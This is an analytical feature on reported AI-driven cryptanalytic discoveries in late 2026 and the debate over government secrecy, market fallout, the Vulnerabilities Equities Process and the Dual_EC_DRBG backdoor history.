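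Many people accused Prince of fear-mongering. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*, pointed out that Cloudflare sells security to websites and that its shares rose 15% on December 3. Cloudflare's plans are better evidence of what the company expected than his posts are. That morning it moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. The announcement was also good marketing, but the work is expensive, and a company that expected attacks within weeks would hardly have chosen 2027.

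The security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the cryptographers he talks to were taking the warnings "deadly seriously", in the sense that the timelines for the transition had abruptly changed. Joyce could agree with that. Prince's larger argument was also about the long term. In an interview the day before the warning, he told Nolan (2026, *‘This isn’t over’*) that he expected AI to make many more mathematical discoveries, some of which would force changes in cryptography.

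### Outages against delay

Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, in which organizations had years to plan and test fixes to programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. ABC News also reported that US officials had blamed recent technology outages on a push to fix security flaws.

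An outage is visible and usually temporary, but nobody can take back recorded traffic. That is a reason to move quickly on key exchange and more cautiously on certificates, since a wrong certificate stops a service at once.

Careful testing doesn't have to take long. Suppose a company must replace the certificates on 10,000 devices, and 1% of the replacements will fail. If it replaces them all in one night, about 100 devices will stop working. If it tries 300 randomly chosen devices first, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and on average only three devices will stop working.

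Organizations that do nothing now are more likely to have to rush later, and many seem to have done little. When a speaker at a conference in Amsterdam on December 3 asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves, nobody raised a hand (*'Don't panic'*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, 2026). Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) cites an estimate that only 27% of companies were on course to upgrade in good time.

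The cost looks manageable if organizations spread it out. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told the conference that the transition might cost a total of 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Zygmunt Lozinski of IBM, which sells help with such upgrades, advised the audience not to panic but to make a plan and carry it out.

### Confusion and falling prices

The government's two messages confused people immediately. Kobie wrote on December 3 that American security agencies couldn't agree on whether AI was a threat to encryption. The joint statement and the NSA release don't strictly contradict each other, but readers had to work that out. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described a "chaotic rollout" that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was.

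Bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 on the morning of December 3, Torpey reported. That was its lowest price since August 2024. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. By December 6, Bitcoin had lost more than 20% and Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, had lost 15%, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

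The fall in prices is poor evidence about the discoveries, because most traders knew only what the public knew. Many traders had also bet with borrowed money, and when prices dropped, exchanges closed out more than $2 billion of those bets, which probably pushed prices down further.

Traders had also noticed that four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since around 2010, had each moved 50 bitcoins to new addresses. Attacking a wallet's signatures requires its public key. Many early wallets display this key permanently, while newer addresses show only a fingerprint of it until the owner spends the coins. The owner or owners may have had inside knowledge, or may just have read the news and moved the coins as a sensible precaution.

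Torpey found no public evidence that anyone had a practical way to break Bitcoin's cryptography. Bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve, secp256k1. A general attack on curves of that size would affect it, but an attack that exploited a feature specific to P-256 might not.

Governments abroad mostly supported the US message. The Straits Times reported that British and German authorities also called for a faster transition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organizations should complete their highest-priority measures by January 1, 2031. In 2025, the centre had already set 2031 as its target for such work, so the date changed little.

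### The case for naming the algorithm

Officially naming the affected algorithm would help defenders set priorities. Suppose a bank has 300 systems that rely on P-256 and 700 on RSA. If it knew that only P-256 was weaker, it could fix those 300 first. If it follows Prince's advice to assume that both are affected, it has to treat all 1,000 alike. Mathematicians outside the government could also study the named algorithm and perhaps check whether the government had exaggerated or understated the problem.

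The argument for secrecy is that naming a problem would show attackers where to look. People work harder on a problem once they know it can be solved, and an AI company can put its computers to work on it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the American work and use it to make its own progress. Prince told Nolan that results like these would need to be carefully reviewed and shared privately with critical organizations first, to prepare the world.

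Partial secrecy has failed before. In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the internet's address system. Software companies released fixes the same day, and he asked others not to speculate about the details for a month. Within two weeks another researcher had publicly guessed the flaw, and a security firm that knew the details had confirmed them by mistake. Operators could at least install a fix by then. Replacing elliptic curves everywhere takes years, so this secret would have to last much longer.

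The American head start may not last. Some estimates put Chinese AI models only about 90 days behind American ones, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. VandeHei reports that the companies' private talks with the government began in the summer. If an American model made one of the discoveries in early September, a Chinese model of similar ability could have existed by early December. A laboratory would still have to ask it the right question and use enough computing power to get the answer. Hackers could also steal the discovery. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

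### How much was still hidden?

By December 3, Valsorda had inferred from the NSA advisory that 256-bit curves were weak, and Schneier had reported hearing the same about P-256. Foreign intelligence agencies could read their blogs. A rival that had planned to divide its effort equally among RSA, elliptic curves and ordinary Diffie–Hellman could save at most two-thirds of it if the government named the weak one, and much less if it already believed Valsorda.

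Defenders would gain more from official confirmation. A bank's board may refuse to base changes to a large budget on an inference that other specialists dispute. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi dismissed the excitement about P-256, writing that "rediscovering a decade-old cryptographic policy" was not the same as discovering a new attack. The agencies would have settled that argument by naming the cryptography at issue.

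The case for withholding the name was therefore weak by December 5 if the public guess was right. Withholding it protected more if the guess was wrong, and the agencies couldn't correct a wrong guess without helping people narrow down the candidates, since each denial would rule one out.

Nobody quoted here asked the agencies to publish the method. It is harder to say whether they should have disclosed how much computing power the attack needs. Defenders need at least a rough figure, but a hostile government could use the same figure to judge whether the method was worth looking for. Even a statement that the attack was "beyond any computer that exists today", if true, would have calmed people without describing the mathematics.

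### Experts who can't explain

Soghoian objects mainly to who was left to inform the public. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but its one short statement named no algorithm, and NIST didn't link to it from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Academic cryptographers were largely silent about the secret findings. As Soghoian understands it, those who know are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke.

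NIST may have had little choice, because withdrawing approval from P-256 alone would have revealed what the other agencies were withholding. Its promise of a faster retirement schedule may be the most it could offer without naming an algorithm. But this constraint doesn't explain why it made the statement so hard to find.

The confidentiality agreements involve a similar trade-off. Without them, the companies would probably have shown outside experts nothing. But the agreements also prevent the people best able to correct a false rumor from doing it, and the public has to interpret hints from people like Prince. Anthropic handled its lattice papers better, since the CIRG panel's assessment came out alongside them. By December 6, no outside panel had published a comparable assessment of the secret discoveries, not even one that judged their severity without giving details.

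### Did the NSA already know?

Soghoian considers this the underlying question, though outsiders can't answer it. The NSA claims to be the largest US employer of mathematicians, and its codebreaking successes are among its most closely guarded secrets.

The NSA has been ahead of academics before. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard. IBM's designers discovered a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA already knew of the attack and asked them to keep it secret. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. The NSA's secret knowledge made a public standard stronger, but the episode also shows that the agency can keep a mathematical method hidden for well over a decade.

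VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA. This suggests that the results surprised the agency, but it might have been just as alarmed if others were about to find something it had been using for years.

Soghoian argues that if the NSA did know, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration by speaking up earlier. This is only partly true, because NIST didn't finish its main replacements until 2024. Organizations warned in 2015, for example, could have moved only to larger curves or RSA keys and would have had to migrate again later. But they would have had more reason to prepare.

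### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying, police work and military operations. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published rules for it in November 2017, when Joyce was its cybersecurity coordinator. Under those rules:

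1. An agency that learns of a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which have five business days to declare an interest.
3. Those agencies try to agree. If they can't, a board votes. Its members include the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy.
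4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the product's maker, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it every year.

Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, on the assumption that someone can repair it. One example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a popular encryption library. Bloomberg reported then that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and exploited it, which the NSA denied. Once the bug was public, programmers could fix it by updating the library and replacing any exposed keys. A faster way of computing discrete logarithms isn't a fault in any product, and a company can't fix an elliptic curve with a patch.

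The rules do mention cryptography, though. An agency that finds a flaw in a cryptographic function the NSA has approved must report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the process. One could read this as covering an attack on P-384, which the NSA still approves, or on P-256 before the agency dropped it in 2015. But the rule could also cover only faulty hardware and software, so Soghoian's "probably" is about right.

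Even if the process had clearly covered mathematics, it might not have changed much in December. It governs only what the government does with its own knowledge, and two companies also had the results. The 2017 rules also let agreements with private partners limit disclosure. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies and the national security apparatus should help make a decision with such large economic effects. The civilian departments on the board only partly meet that demand, because they also deliberate in secret.

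### Dual_EC_DRBG

Distrust of the NSA stems partly from Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that the NSA wrote and NIST approved in 2006. It generates the unpredictable numbers that computers need to make keys. The algorithm uses a secret number *s* and two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve such as P-256. For each output, it adds together *s* copies of Q and releases most of the bits of the horizontal coordinate of the result, *s*Q. The horizontal coordinate of *s*P becomes the next secret number.

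Anyone who chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q. That person can predict everything the generator will produce:

1. Take one output and guess its 16 missing bits, which allows only 65,536 possibilities. The right guess gives the point *s*Q.
2. Multiply that point by *d*. The result is *ds*Q, which equals *s*P.
3. Read off its horizontal coordinate, which is the generator's next secret number.

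A web server sends some random numbers unencrypted at the start of a connection. If it used this generator, an eavesdropper who knew *d* could often use those numbers to work out the server's secret key. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find *d*.

Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out the danger in 2007. In 2013, The New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes the newspaper as reporting that the NSA had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". NIST removed the algorithm from its standards in April 2014. A panel of experts that NIST had asked for recommendations published its conclusions that July, Lincoln Daily News reported. The law had required NIST to consult the NSA on such standards.

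The weakness also endangered Americans. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall code. Researchers then showed that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with their own so that they could decrypt customers' traffic.

Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write that the disclosure made some governments and companies more eager for their own standards, but that almost a decade later no credible alternative to NIST had emerged. They say the affair revealed at best a weakness in how NIST develops standards, and at worst "nefarious intent" by a government agency.

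This history is a good reason to doubt the NSA when it decides what the public may know, but a weaker reason to reject ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Academic and industry cryptographers designed both in an open competition, and neither relies on fixed points of unexplained origin. ML-KEM generates the large table of numbers in its equations from a fresh random seed for each key, so there is no shared table in which someone could have planted a secret. People who follow the NSA's advice also stop relying on elliptic curves, which would make any attack the NSA might have on those curves less useful.

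### The government's reply

On December 5, the administration and the two companies coordinated their public statements. "Bank accounts are not being drained," a US official told Caputo and colleagues, adding that people didn't need to hoard food and that the world wasn't ending. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a written statement that cooperation between the companies and government was essential to national security. In these remarks, neither official explained why the agencies hadn't named an algorithm or answered Soghoian's question about what the NSA knew.

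OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the arrangement more directly. On a podcast that aired on December 6, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", according to Geo News.

The government may want much more control. According to two unnamed people cited in the same story, the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI research on cryptography and a first look at any significant findings. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The NSA did not respond to a request for comment.

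Soghoian thinks the plan will fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He also questioned whether the public could trust an agency that both protects and attacks encryption, since, as Wheatley quotes him, one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. A short pause is easier to defend because it gives organizations time to upgrade before anyone improves the attacks. But it also stops American researchers from learning how far the weaknesses extend, and foreign researchers don't have to wait.

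US companies employ cryptographers from many countries, so a clearance rule would also force them to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve the work for Americans. One of the unnamed sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Reuters couldn't determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.
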